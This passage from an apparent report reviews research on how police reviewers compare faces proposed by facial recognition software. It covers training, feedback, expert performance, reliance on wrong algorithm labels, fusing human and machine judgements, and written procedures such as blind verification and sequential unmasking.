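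The researchers tested 60 students on one set of images and 121 people online on other sets. They scored the students by the chance that a student would rate a random pair of images of the same person as more alike than a random pair of images of different people. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The online results below are for the Glasgow test.

| Subject of the slides | Students, before and after | Online participants, before and after |
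|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 0.83 to 0.88 | 81% to 86% correct |
| Mouth and face shape | 0.82 to 0.83 | 81% to 74% correct |
| Conflict resolution | 0.87 to 0.85 | 79% to 76% correct |

The 6% gain that Towler and colleagues report is relative to the starting score, and equals about five percentage points. They say it accounts for roughly half of examiners' advantage over novices. This is a fair estimate, since examiners scored 89% and novices 78% in the 2017 study, but it compares different people on different tests.

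The most useful result for police is that the gain came from people learning to reject more non-mated pairs (images of two different people), without a detectable loss of true matches. The online participants also judged pairs with one sharp and one poor image, as in a comparison with a camera still. Their overall accuracy on these pairs did not improve significantly, but they got better at the non-mated ones.

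The other findings on features are less consistent. *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy* reports that in the 2017 study, rating all 11 features before answering helped novices with mated pairs but not with non-mated ones, the opposite pattern. Megreya and Bindemann found that telling people to look at the eyebrows helped, while telling them to look at the ears made them worse. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce those results online in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* and failed. They point out that a one-line instruction to look at the ears gives much less help than slides with labelled pictures and examples.

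Carragher and colleagues also gave the ear-and-marks slides to people matching masked faces. Among the 90 participants, d' rose from 1.32 to 1.56 in the trained group and stayed about the same in the control group. However, the groups did not differ significantly on the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.078).

Both groups also became more willing to answer "same" as the test went on. By a rough calculation from their average d' and c, the control group's wrong acceptances rose from about 16% to 22%, while the trained group's stayed near 21%. In this experiment, the training seems to have offset a rise in wrong acceptances but did not bring them below where they started. Trained people also slowed down from 4.5 to 5.7 seconds a pair, which is a small delay.

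Ears and small marks might be especially useful for checking an algorithm's candidates. The software crops the face and shrinks it to a small square before comparing it, so it may lose details that a reviewer can still see in the original photographs. Checking those details would make the review more independent of the algorithm's score. But none of these experiments used look-alikes from a search of a large gallery, and a reviewer can't compare ears that are under a hood or only a few pixels wide. Keeping photographs from several angles, as NIST advises, would help with at least one of the two faces being compared.

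UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) reported that several organisations were looking to adopt the training. This seems reasonable because the training takes only six minutes, even though participants took the test straight afterwards and it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

Agencies should not rely on trainees' opinions to judge whether training worked, though. In the online experiment, 91% of those taught about ears and marks said their accuracy had improved, but so did 86% of those taught about mouths and face shape, a group whose accuracy had fallen. *Face matching and metacognition* describes a theory that skill and insight into one's own skill rest on the same process, so training one should improve the other. People's failure to tell helpful training from harmful training is some evidence against that theory, although their ratings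 don't directly test whether they can tell which of their answers are wrong.

### Practice with feedback

Another method is to let people practise comparing pairs of faces and tell them after each pair whether they were right, so that they can learn which differences matter. White, Kemp and Jenkins (2014), in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, found that such feedback steadily improved performance on a standard test. In a second experiment, the benefit carried over to new and more varied faces for which people received no feedback, but it was specific to people who had done badly on a screening test.

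That suggests feedback is more useful for weak reviewers than for good ones. The evidence is also mixed, as Towler and colleagues note, citing an earlier experiment by Alenezi and Bindemann. Feedback leaves trainees to discover their own rule, which may be a bad one, whereas feature training gives them a rule taken from experts.

In police work, reviewers rarely find out whether their decisions were correct. A reviewer who rejects the right person may never hear about it, and one who accepts the wrong person may hear only that the investigator agreed. Feedback training therefore needs photographs of people whose identities are known for certain, which in practice means using exercises rather than live cases.

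The mix of pairs in the exercise also matters. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, had students compare faces with identity cards. In two of their three experiments, 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs were non-mated, and people received feedback after every pair, after errors only, or never. With feedback, people leaned towards whichever answer was usually right. Those who saw mostly non-mated pairs rejected more of them but also missed more of the true matches. Without feedback, this shift was weaker or not detectable. (There were only 83 and 85 students in the two experiments, split among nine conditions, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.)

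Of these studies, this one comes closest to training reviewers on lists full of wrong candidates. It suggests that such practice would teach people to reject candidates more often, which is different from teaching them to tell faces apart. Rejecting more often is reasonable when nine in ten candidates are wrong, because it reduces the total number of mistakes. But the same habit may work badly in a unit where the suspect is usually on the list.

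### How examiners and super-recognisers differ from novices

Facial examiners are more accurate than novices but far from perfect. They scored 11 percentage points higher than novices in the study of features, and about 20 points higher than ordinary reviewers on the passport office's lists of eight faces.

Ng, reviewing earlier research, reports that examiners had only a slight advantage over students, and that it was clearest when they had longer to look. In another study Ng reviews, experts drew conclusions from poor images more cautiously than students, who were more prone to false matches. Examiners may therefore be useful as a safeguard partly because they are patient and cautious, as well as better at comparing faces. A police force that gives examiners only a few seconds per candidate should not expect the accuracy they can reach with more time.

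Turning the photographs upside down makes it harder to take in a face as a whole, and it usually makes novices much less accurate. Towler and colleagues report that examiners lose less accuracy, presumably because they rely more on single features. After their three-day course, the trained police staff still did not compare faces as examiners do. They did not show the examiners' smaller loss of accuracy, and their ratings of individual features were no more informative than the control group's.

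Super-recognisers are people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces. Towler and colleagues describe two routes to high accuracy, a quick one that uses the whole face and a slow one that uses its features. They argue that examiners have learned the slow route and that super-recognisers' skill is different in kind. Super-recognisers keep their advantage when a mask covers the lower face, but according to research that Carragher and colleagues cite, their accuracy falls as much as everyone else's.

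People with extraordinary face recognition ability are also not always better than others at matching faces. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* describes seven such people who took two matching tests. Three beat a control group on one test and five on the other, but only two did so on both. A police force that recruits such people should therefore use more than one test, including at least one that resembles the work they will do.

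### Training, selection or mentoring

Examiners may be better at comparing faces because of their training, because people with a natural ability become examiners, or because senior colleagues teach them on the job. Given their own results, Towler and colleagues doubt that formal courses explain much of the difference, but they add that examiners get more rigorous training than the three-day course provides.

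Experience alone does not seem to make staff accurate at matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers who compared photographs with live people accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, and that officers did no better than students in a further test. Several studies have found no link between years of service and accuracy, but they covered staff who make many quick decisions and rarely find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn.

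Examiners get more help from senior colleagues, who check their comparisons, discuss individual features with them and tell them when they are wrong. Dowsett and Burton found some experimental support for this explanation. Weaker performers who had worked alongside stronger ones did better on later tests by themselves.

Selection is harder to rule out. People who naturally attend to small details may be more likely to apply for the job and stay in it, which could explain why examiners compare faces differently from novices, although Towler and colleagues argue that natural talent or motivation would not. Novices can learn part of what examiners know from the six-minute slides, but this doesn't show how examiners came to know it. To find out, researchers would have to test recruits before their training and follow them for several years, including those who leave.

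An employer can hire examiners without knowing whether their skill is inborn or learned, because the cause makes little difference if a candidate does well on several good tests. It matters more for existing staff, whom the employer can train or mentor but can't select again.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

People who are good at judging faces may still be easily swayed by a machine. In the last experiment of the thesis, Ng compared 28 professionals, 17 of them facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces. They first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw a label from an AI system, rated their trust in the label from 0 to 100, and answered again. Ng told them that the system's reliability was unknown, but half of the labels were wrong.

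| Group | Label | Correct answers | d' | Trust in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Right | 95% | 2.93 | 55 |
| Professionals | Wrong | 72% | 1.21 | 35 |
| Novices | Right | 88% | 2.23 | 72 |
| Novices | Wrong | 68% | 0.99 | 52 |

The professionals were clearly better than the novices when the label was right, but when it was wrong their lead shrank to under four percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The professionals trusted the labels less and changed their answers less often overall. Yet they changed a right answer to a wrong one almost as often as novices did. On non-mated pairs, which show two different people, professionals did this 8.8% of the time and novices 9.4%. On mated pairs, which show the same person, the figures were 14.8% and 15.5%. The errors on non-mated pairs matter most for wrongful arrests, because in those cases professionals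 had correctly rejected a face and then accepted it because of a wrong label.

The fall from 95% to 72% overstates the harm, however. It combines the damage from wrong labels with the help from right ones. If the percentages for changed answers refer to wrongly labelled pairs, changes for the worse explain about 12 of the 24 points, and right labels presumably explain the rest by correcting people's own mistakes. (The thesis does not state whether the accuracy figures describe first or final answers. Final answers fit better, because nobody had seen a pair's label when they first judged it.)

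Wrong labels can lower d' just by shifting people's criterion from pair to pair, as the figures from Howard and colleagues' experiment showed. These shifts go in opposite directions on mated and non-mated pairs and so tend to cancel out in c, which may be why Ng found no overall change in the criterion. The fall in d' therefore does not mean that the experts saw the faces less clearly.

Half of the labels were wrong, so they contained no information and the best policy was to ignore them. The professionals could not have known this at the start, and a real algorithm would be right far more often on ordinary pairs. The closest police equivalent is a search for someone who is not in the gallery. The experiment was also small, and it did not separate the 17 examiners from the other professionals, who included facial reviewers and police investigators. Examiners alone might have relied less on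 the labels. Even so, the results give a police force little reason to assume that hiring face experts will by itself prevent reliance on the algorithm.

### Training people on the machine's errors

Courses could address this reliance directly by warning reviewers about the software's typical mistakes, slipping known wrong candidates into their practice lists, and telling them which ones they missed. The international guidelines for facial comparison training recommend teaching about automated systems, but the tests by Towler and colleagues measured only how well people matched faces. Feature training and ordinary feedback don't cover the software either.

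In the experiments on similarity scores and labels, telling people how accurate an aid was did not stop them from accepting its errors. According to Weatherford and colleagues, Papesh and colleagues found that in a related task people kept missing mismatched faces when these were rare, even after being warned about their incorrect decisions, told to think carefully and given a chance to reconsider. Those people had no algorithm to rely on, so the result applies only partly to police searches, but it suggests that telling people to be careful does little to prevent such errors.

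Studies of other decision aids suggest that experts are harder to sway than novices. Ng cites a study in which an aid for spotting weapons in X-ray images of luggage improved novices' performance but not that of professionals. In health care, people with less clinical experience changed their decisions more often after seeing a computer's advice. In a study of agricultural vehicles, people who knew the field relied less on automation. This resistance helps experts when the machine is wrong, but it can also keep them from benefiting from correct advice, as may have happened in the luggage study.

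Luggage screening is only partly comparable. A screener who overlooks a gun can recognise it once somebody points it out, so feedback teaches something definite. A reviewer faced with a look-alike has no such object to find, and must decide whether an ear that looks slightly different is a different ear or the same one from another angle. These three studies also compared people with different amounts of experience, so they don't show what a course on the machine's errors would achieve.

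Showing people those errors could also backfire, because a trainee who has just watched the software fail ten times may start to reject its good candidates as well. Ng notes that people tend to trust a new automated system at first, largely on faith, and that this trust falls rapidly once they see it make mistakes. In Ng's experiment, people distrusted wrong labels more than right ones by about 20 points out of 100, so they had some sense of which labels were wrong. A good course would widen that gap instead of lowering trust in right and wrong labels alike.

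### Testing for scepticism without discernment

A test must measure how often reviewers accept true matches to show whether a course has taught them to tell good candidates from bad ones or only to say no more often. Suppose a group of reviewers accepts 80% of mated pairs (two photos of the same person) and rejects 80% of non-mated ones. One course teaches them to see differences between faces that they used to miss. Another only makes them more suspicious, so their d', which measures how well they tell the two kinds of pair apart, stays the same. The last row shows the results for a reviewer who rejects everyone without looking.

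| Reviewers | Non-mated pairs rejected | Mated pairs accepted | d' | Score if half the pairs are non-mated | Score if nine in ten are non-mated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 80% | 1.7 | 80% | 80% |
| Trained to discern | 90% | 80% | 2.1 | 85% | 89% |
| Trained to be suspicious | 90% | 66% | 1.7 | 78% | 88% |
| Rejects everyone | 100% | 0% | 0 | 50% | 90% |

If the test contained only wrong candidates, the two courses would look equally good, and the reviewer who rejects every pair without looking would get full marks. A test in which nine in ten pairs are non-mated is little better, because that reviewer still scores highest. The balanced test separates the two courses, but its single score doesn't show why they differ. To show why, the organisers have to report results for mated and non-mated pairs separately.

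Suspicion, much like a stricter threshold in software, leads people to accept fewer wrong matches but miss more correct ones. Noyes and Hill, in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*, give an example in which cutting an algorithm's wrong acceptances from 10% to 0.1% raises its missed matches from 13% to 53%.

A force might still want the suspicious reviewers. In the example, out of 100 pairs of each kind, their suspicion prevents ten wrong acceptances and loses 14 true matches. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong candidate does at least 1.4 times as much harm as missing a right one. Where nine in ten candidates are wrong, suspicion prevents about six wrong acceptances for every true match lost, which is a much better trade-off. But a force can make reviewers more cautious by adding a rule or changing their instructions, without paying for a course.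 And if it believes the course has made reviewers more skilled, it won't look for the suspects they now miss.

The test also needs cases in which the machine is right and cases in which it is wrong, for both mated and non-mated pairs, to measure whether trainees can tell when to overrule it. Otherwise they could pass by always agreeing or disagreeing with the machine. The wrong candidates should be look-alikes from a search of a large gallery, because easier ones would make every course look good. Some of the test should come weeks later and without feedback, since that is how reviewers work.

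The number of pairs also matters, particularly if a force uses the test to decide who may review searches. Many of the tests in these studies gave each person only about ten non-mated pairs before training and ten after, which is enough to compare large groups but not to certify an individual. A reviewer who wrongly accepts one of ten could have a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

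## Experiments on judging independently and combining judgements

In most of the experiments on scores and labels, a person saw the software's answer and then made the final decision. A force could instead have the reviewer compare the faces without seeing that answer and record how sure they are. A formula then combines this rating with the algorithm's score, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide how far to trust the software. Researchers call this fusion, and they usually rescale the algorithm's scores to the range of the human ratings and take the average.

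### Why the errors must differ

Suppose a reviewer and two algorithms rate four pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person).

| Pair | Truth | Reviewer | Algorithm A | Average with A | Algorithm B | Average with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | +2 | +1 | +1.5 | +3 | +2.5 |
| 2 | Same | −1 | +3 | +1 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | Different | −3 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 |
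| 4 | Different | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |

The reviewer and both algorithms each get three of the four pairs right. The reviewer and algorithm A make their mistakes on different pairs, so their average is right on all four. Algorithm B makes the same mistake as the reviewer, so averaging the two gains nothing. Averaging with A also works because the wrong answers were hesitant. If the reviewer had rated the second pair −3, the average with A would have been 0.

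More generally, suppose two judges have sensitivities d'₁ and d'₂ and random errors of the same size, with a correlation of ρ. The sensitivity of their average is:

d' = (d'₁ + d'₂) / √[2(1 + ρ)]

Two judges who each have a d' of 2 reach a combined d' of 2.8 if their errors are unrelated, 2.3 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 2 if their errors are identical. When the judges are unequal, the weaker one can make the result worse. The weaker judge helps only if their d' is more than 41% of the stronger judge's when their errors are unrelated, or more than 73% when the correlation is 0.5.

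### Examiners and algorithms in 2018

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms on the same 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. The specialists and the fingerprint examiners had three months and could use their own tools, while the students took the test in one sitting. Everyone answered on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair (0.5 is guessing).

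| Group | Number | Median AUC of individuals | Median AUC of averaged groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.0 with four people |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.93 with two, 0.98 with ten |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 0.98 with two, 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 with ten |

The three specialist groups did not differ significantly from one another, and each included at least one person who scored below the typical student. The four algorithms, built between 2015 and 2017, scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96.

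Averaging one examiner's judgements with those of the best algorithm gave a median of 1.0, which was better than averaging the judgements of two examiners. Combining an examiner with the oldest algorithm brought no improvement, as one would expect from such a weak algorithm. Adding the second-best algorithm to the examiner and the best algorithm didn't help either, perhaps because the two algorithms made similar errors or because there was little left to improve.

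According to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an examiner and the leading algorithm together had perfect median accuracy, so at least half of the examiners reached it, but not necessarily all. A perfect score is also easier to reach on a short test. This one had 12 mated and eight non-mated pairs, which give only 96 comparisons between a mated and a non-mated pair. The best algorithm alone ranked 92 of them correctly, leaving only four for the examiners to help with.

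### When adding a person helps or harms

Averages over a group don't show whether a particular reviewer should take part. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) propose combining two judgements only if the judges are about equally accurate, which they call the proximal accuracy rule. The idea comes from other fields. For example, in a study of 140 doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer, a group's pooled diagnoses were more accurate than its best doctor's only when the doctors had similar accuracy.

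The researchers reanalysed two existing tests. In the first, 27 examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people who had attended a professional meeting saw 84 pairs of faces for 30 seconds each. The algorithm was a network published in 2015. The second was the 2018 test, with its best algorithm. For every combination of two judges, the researchers averaged the ratings and subtracted the better judge's AUC from the AUC of the average. The result is positive if combining the ratings helped.

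The benefit shrank as the gap between the partners grew. In the first test, the correlation between gap and benefit was −0.74 across all 2,628 possible pairs of people and −0.90 when each person worked with the algorithm. The formula above predicts this pattern, but the tests also show that a reviewer can score well below the algorithm and still improve the result. In the first test, the algorithm scored 0.947 and generally gained from people who scored at least 0.855. In the second, it scored 0.958 and gained from people who scored as low as about 0.770.

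The researchers then compared whole systems. One of these, "intelligent fusion", averages the algorithm's judgements with those of people inside the permitted gap and replaces everyone else's judgements with the algorithm's.

| Who judges the pairs | Mean AUC, first test | Mean AUC, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Algorithm averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
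| Intelligent fusion | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| People in random pairs | 0.946 | 0.874 |

In the first test, including everyone's ratings raised the average result above that of the algorithm alone, but 18 of the 73 combinations scored below the algorithm, the lowest at 0.874. In the second test, including everyone lowered the average below the algorithm's result. A police force that gave every reviewer's rating equal weight could therefore lose accuracy because of its weakest reviewers.

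The advantage of intelligent fusion is probably smaller in practice. Phillips and colleagues chose the permitted gap that gave the best results on the same data they used to evaluate it, and they measured everyone's accuracy on the same face pairs. An employer would have to estimate accuracy from an earlier test, and some people would be wrongly included or excluded by chance. The results for the best pairs of people have the same problem. No result can fall far below the algorithm's own score, because the system excludes the weakest people.

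The permitted gap was also about twice as large in the second test (0.188, against 0.092), so a force can't simply copy either number. If the formula above holds, a gap of 0.092 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between human and machine errors, and a gap of 0.188 to almost none. This rough calculation suggests that the permitted gap depends on the images and the algorithm as well as on the reviewers.

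### Pairs and small groups of reviewers

A police force with no suitable algorithm score can still average several people's judgements. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 members of the public judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. They compared averaging three people's answers with averaging one person's three answers.

| Judgements averaged | Overall accuracy | Mated pairs correct | Non-mated pairs correct |
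|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first attempt | 81.8% | 85.0% | 78.7% |
| Same person, three attempts | 84.0% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Two different people | 84.9% | 89.9% | 80.0% |
| Three different people | 88.5% | 95.2% | 81.7% |

Combining answers from different people helped more than combining one person's repeated answers, because different people's errors overlapped less. The correlation between two people's answers was about 0.54, compared with about 0.7 between two attempts by the same person.

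The gain came mostly from finding more true matches. Three people together still wrongly accepted 18% of pairs showing different people, down from 21% for one person, and wrong acceptances became more common when one person repeated the task. This was partly because people answered "same" more often as the session went on. When another 83 people did the task once a week instead, this tendency was weaker, and averaging three people's answers cut wrong acceptances from 23% to 15%.

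The groups of two needed the six-point scale. If two people can answer only "same" or "different", combining their answers changes nothing when they agree, and when they disagree the tie has to be broken at random. A force can instead require both to say "same", which is the effect of a rule that a second person must verify each match. Two people like Anna in the earlier example, who each accept 84% of mated pairs and 16% of non-mated pairs, would then jointly accept about 71% and 3% if their errors were unrelated. This would greatly reduce wrong matches but also lose many right ones, and people's errors on look-alikes are probably related.

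Combining judgements improved accuracy most on pairs that about 70% of individuals got right. On a pair that most people get wrong, averaging more people's judgements makes a wrong answer more likely. A photo and its closest look-alike from a large gallery may well be such a pair, so agreement among three reviewers on a candidate is weaker evidence than it appears.

Larger groups bring diminishing returns. In an earlier experiment that Carragher and Hancock describe, a group of 40 improved performance by 21%, and a group of four achieved half that gain. Choosing members for their test scores also helps, but *Improving face identification with specialist teams* found that the gains from selection were "surprisingly modest" and that combining the members' decisions brought further gains.

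A mixed team might make more varied errors. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared 37 super-recognisers, 16 forensic examiners and 10 neural networks on a very hard proficiency test. The super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned towards "same person", while the examiners were slow and had no such bias. The networks differed from both groups in how they measured similarity. All three groups reached similarly high accuracy, which makes them good candidates for combining judgements under the proximal accuracy rule.

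Reviewers could also discuss a case instead of having their ratings averaged. Phillips and colleagues report that experiments have found similar gains from both methods. But averaging can also include a machine's rating, and it keeps a record of what each person thought before hearing anyone else.

### Answering first and revising later

A compromise is to have the reviewer record a judgement, see the algorithm's output and then decide whether to change the judgement. Mueller and colleagues, Ng, and the experiment on time pressure all used this sequence. It lets researchers see who changes an answer, but they need a comparison group that sees the label from the start to find out whether answering first protects people from a wrong label.

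Answering first doesn't give complete protection, since some of Ng's professionals still gave up a correct rejection after seeing a wrong label. But it does keep a record of the reviewer's first answer. A supervisor can see that the reviewer rejected the candidate and changed their answer only after the software disagreed, and a formula can combine the first rating with the software's score, whatever the reviewer decided later.

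People are bad at combining their own judgements with an algorithm's. In the earlier experiments with an accurate aid, 101 people scored, on average, almost 13 percentage points below the aid. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, those experiments used the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, which also supplied the first dataset for the 2025 study of fusion. When a formula averaged people's ratings with an algorithm's scores, three-quarters of the combinations did at least as well as the algorithm. The contrast is large but only suggestive, because the algorithms, participants and measures of accuracy were different.

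One reason may be that people misjudge how much weight their own judgement deserves. Afterwards, 29 of the 101 participants said they were probably or definitely better at matching faces than the computer. Those 29 had gained 6.6 percentage points from its help, compared with 10.2 for the others. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) call the human operator a limiting factor in this kind of team. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the same data against statistical models of collaboration. Later work cites them for the finding that people use such aids poorly.

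### If the algorithm is far more accurate

Today's best algorithms are right more than 99.9% of the time on standard sets of good photographs. The formula shows that averaging in a human reviewer's judgements can make such results worse. If an algorithm has an AUC of 0.999, a simple average of its judgements and a reviewer's is more accurate than the algorithm alone only if the reviewer's AUC on the same images is above about 0.90, even when their errors are unrelated. If the errors correlate at 0.4, the reviewer needs about 0.98, which many would not reach.

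But the harm comes from giving the reviewer and the machine equal weight. With the right weights, a weaker judge whose errors are unrelated to the machine's always adds some information. Anna is about five times more likely to answer "same" when a pair shows one person than when it shows two (84% ÷ 16%). Her "same" would raise a candidate's 5% chance of being the suspect to about 22%, and her "different" would lower it to about 1%. The difficulty is that someone has to measure those weights on images like the ones police use.

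Accuracy also depends heavily on the images. The 2015 network that scored 0.947 on the first test in the 2025 study appears to be the one that scored only 0.68 on the 20 hard pairs in 2018. Even those hard pairs were roughly frontal photographs, taken with one good camera within one academic year, and the 2018 study called for tests on low-quality images and video. An algorithm's score on good photographs doesn't show whether it would beat a reviewer on a dark still from a ceiling camera, because people also do much worse on such pictures and none of these fusion experiments included them.

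### The algorithm has already chosen the faces

In all of these fusion experiments, researchers chose the pairs of faces. In a police search, the algorithm chooses the candidates, so a reviewer who never sees a score is still not fully independent. She knows the software rated the listed faces as similar to the search image, and the wrong candidates among them are the people she is most likely to mistake for a match.

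This makes her answer weaker evidence. In Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, participants were about eight times as likely to answer "same" for a true match as for a look-alike from the least strict band of false match rates, but only about three times as likely when the look-alike came from the strictest band. A force that measured its reviewers on ordinary pairs would give their agreement too much weight.

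Averaging could undo a correct rejection. Suppose the best look-alike among 19 million photographs gets a rescaled score of +3 from the algorithm, and the reviewer, who has noticed a different ear, rates the pair −2. The average is +0.5, which counts as a match. Most laboratory pairs don't pose this problem, because an accurate algorithm rarely gives strangers such a high score. But a search for someone who is not in the gallery always ranks the highest-scoring stranger first. If a force wants human review mainly to prevent wrongful arrests, it should let the reviewer's rejection stand regardless of the average, and accept that it will lose some true matches.

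## Written procedures and legal rules for reviewing a candidate

A police force's procedures determine who sees the score, whether anyone checks the match, whether a reviewer's rejection stands and what the investigator may do with the match. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2024) points out that even facial recognition that performs acceptably can do harm if the procedures or training are inadequate.

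Much of the written guidance comes from two bodies, neither of which can compel police forces to follow it. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) brings together mostly American agencies that compare faces. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which NIST runs, reviews forensic standards and lists those it endorses in a registry.

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) divides the work into analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). It excludes facial recognition algorithms, so it contains no advice on candidates whom software has picked for their likeness to the suspect. A careful reviewer of a candidate list therefore has to combine ACE-V with rules from other documents.

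### Before the reviewer opens the list

The reviewer first decides whether the probe image is good enough to search. This is meant to prevent searches with pictures that have too little detail to tell the suspect from a look-alike. OSAC lists resolution, lighting, focus, angle and obstructions as things to check, but sets no minimum. American police have no common minimum either, as Clare Garvie wrote in 2023 for NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. Some forces allow searches with artists' sketches, and New York police have submitted photographs of celebrities who resembled the suspect. Officers have also pasted another person's open eyes over a suspect's closed ones. The US Department of Justice recommends that forces set minimum quality criteria.

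Algorithms and people both make more mistakes with poor images in experiments, which supports checking image quality, but the experiments don't show how poor an image must be before it should be rejected. AI tools that sharpen faces make this harder to judge because they can make a poor image look good. OSAC (2026) knows of no research on how such tools affect police searches, and tells reviewers to base their final opinion on the original image.

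Next, the reviewer writes down what the probe image shows, such as a notch in the left ear, before looking at any candidate. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees a mole on a candidate's cheek may mistake a dark smudge on the suspect's cheek for the same mole. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Minimum Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2024) requires a record of the features visible in the unknown image, but it doesn't require the reviewer to make that record first. The case for that order rests on expert agreement. Stewart and Kukucka showed that random scores can change how alike two faces look, so a candidate's face could plausibly change how a reviewer reads a blurred image. They did not test whether taking notes first prevents this.

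### Comparing the faces and recording why

Morphological comparison means comparing faces feature by feature. It is meant to keep reviewers from deciding on general resemblance alone. OSAC recommends it for every kind of facial comparison, based mainly on practitioners' collective experience. Reviewers work from a standard list of facial features, and OSAC (2026) added a revised version of the list to its registry in August.

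The experimental evidence for the method is mixed. Slides about ears and facial marks helped people recognise more often that two photos showed different people. Rating all 11 features helped novices only when the photos showed the same person, and the three-day course for British police staff did not improve their results on casework images. There is better evidence for OSAC's advice on what to avoid. OSAC bans measuring distances and angles on photographs, because research found the results inconsistent. It also advises against sorting features into types such as "Roman nose", which observers apply inconsistently. OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023) cites an experiment in which teaching people to classify the shapes of features did not notably help them.

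Reviewers need to look separately for differences because the software has already selected the candidates for their similarities. A reviewer who stops after finding five matching features has mostly confirmed that the algorithm works. A difference counts against a candidate only if the camera angle, the expression or the years between the photographs cannot explain it. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of slides by a Canadian psychologist, lists questions to ask about a case, including when police took the candidate's photograph and whether the database held other photographs of the same person. If a candidate's ear lobe is attached in all six custody photographs but hangs free in the probe, the angle of a single custody photograph does not explain the difference.

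Only expert agreement directly supports a rule that reviewers must list the differences between two faces before giving an opinion. The closest thing to experimental support is the training on ears and facial marks, which helped because people got better at recognizing when two photos showed different people.

The reviewer then records the reasons, which makes it harder to invent a justification later and easier for a colleague to find a mistake. OSAC requires the report to name the database, the method, its limits and the scale of opinions used. It must also disclose if nobody verified the result, or if no published figures exist for how well the method performs. The number of candidates and the chosen candidate's rank go in the case file, but the report need not include them, and the guide does not specifically require the score. An investigator could therefore receive a report that meets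 the standard without learning that the match was weak or that a runner-up scored almost as high.

The experiments on face matching have not tested whether writing down reasons makes people more accurate. The benefit is clearer after an error, when the notes show how it happened. According to Garvie's article for NACDL, most American jurisdictions do not require notes on how an officer concluded that two faces match, and few agencies have rules on keeping the search data.

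### Blind verification

A second person can check a match by reading the first person's reasoning or by comparing the faces afresh. OSAC counts both as verification. It recommends verification in a full examination but only permits it when someone reviews a candidate list, which is where most police matches begin. Verification is blind only if the second person compares the faces afresh without knowing the first person's conclusion. This is meant to keep the second person from repeating the first person's mistake.

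Howard and colleagues' experiment gives this step good but indirect support, because a "same person" label raised wrong acceptances from 19% to 25% even when volunteers were told it came from a human. Suppose two such volunteers must both accept a candidate and their errors are unrelated. If the second doesn't know the first's answer, 3.6% of strangers get past both. If the second knows that the first said "same", 4.8% do. Sharing the first answer therefore lets through about a third more wrong matches, while the share of true matches that both accept barely rises, from 49% to 50%. The 3.6% and 4.8% figures are probably too low for a police search, because close look-alikes tend to fool both people.

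A force can accidentally undermine blind verification by sending the verifier only accepted candidates, because the verifier then knows what the first reviewer decided. A supervisor could avoid this by sending the accepted candidate with two rejected ones, and by sometimes sending a list from which the reviewer accepted nobody.

Danish forensic analysts use a double-blind procedure with full documentation and a scale from −3 to +3, according to Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations*. Each full comparison takes half a day, so the procedure is practical for one or two candidates in a serious case, but not for every face on a long list.

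### Sequential unmasking

Reviewers cannot ignore information they have already absorbed, so forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking, in which the analyst gets each new piece of information only after recording a judgement based on the earlier pieces. The method was first proposed for DNA analysis. A version for facial recognition could have four stages.

| Stage | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer records before continuing |
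|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe image, its date and details of the camera | Whether the image is fit for use, and which features it shows |
| 2 | The candidates' photographs in random order, with their dates | An opinion on each candidate, with similarities and differences |
| 3 | The algorithm's scores and ranking | Any change of opinion, and the reason |
| 4 | Addresses, criminal records and other facts of the case | Any doubt that these facts raise, without altering the earlier opinion |

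Reviewers see the image dates early because they need them to judge whether ageing could explain a difference. They see the candidate's criminal record last because it is irrelevant to comparing facial features. Reviewers may change their opinion at the third stage, but their first opinion stays on file.

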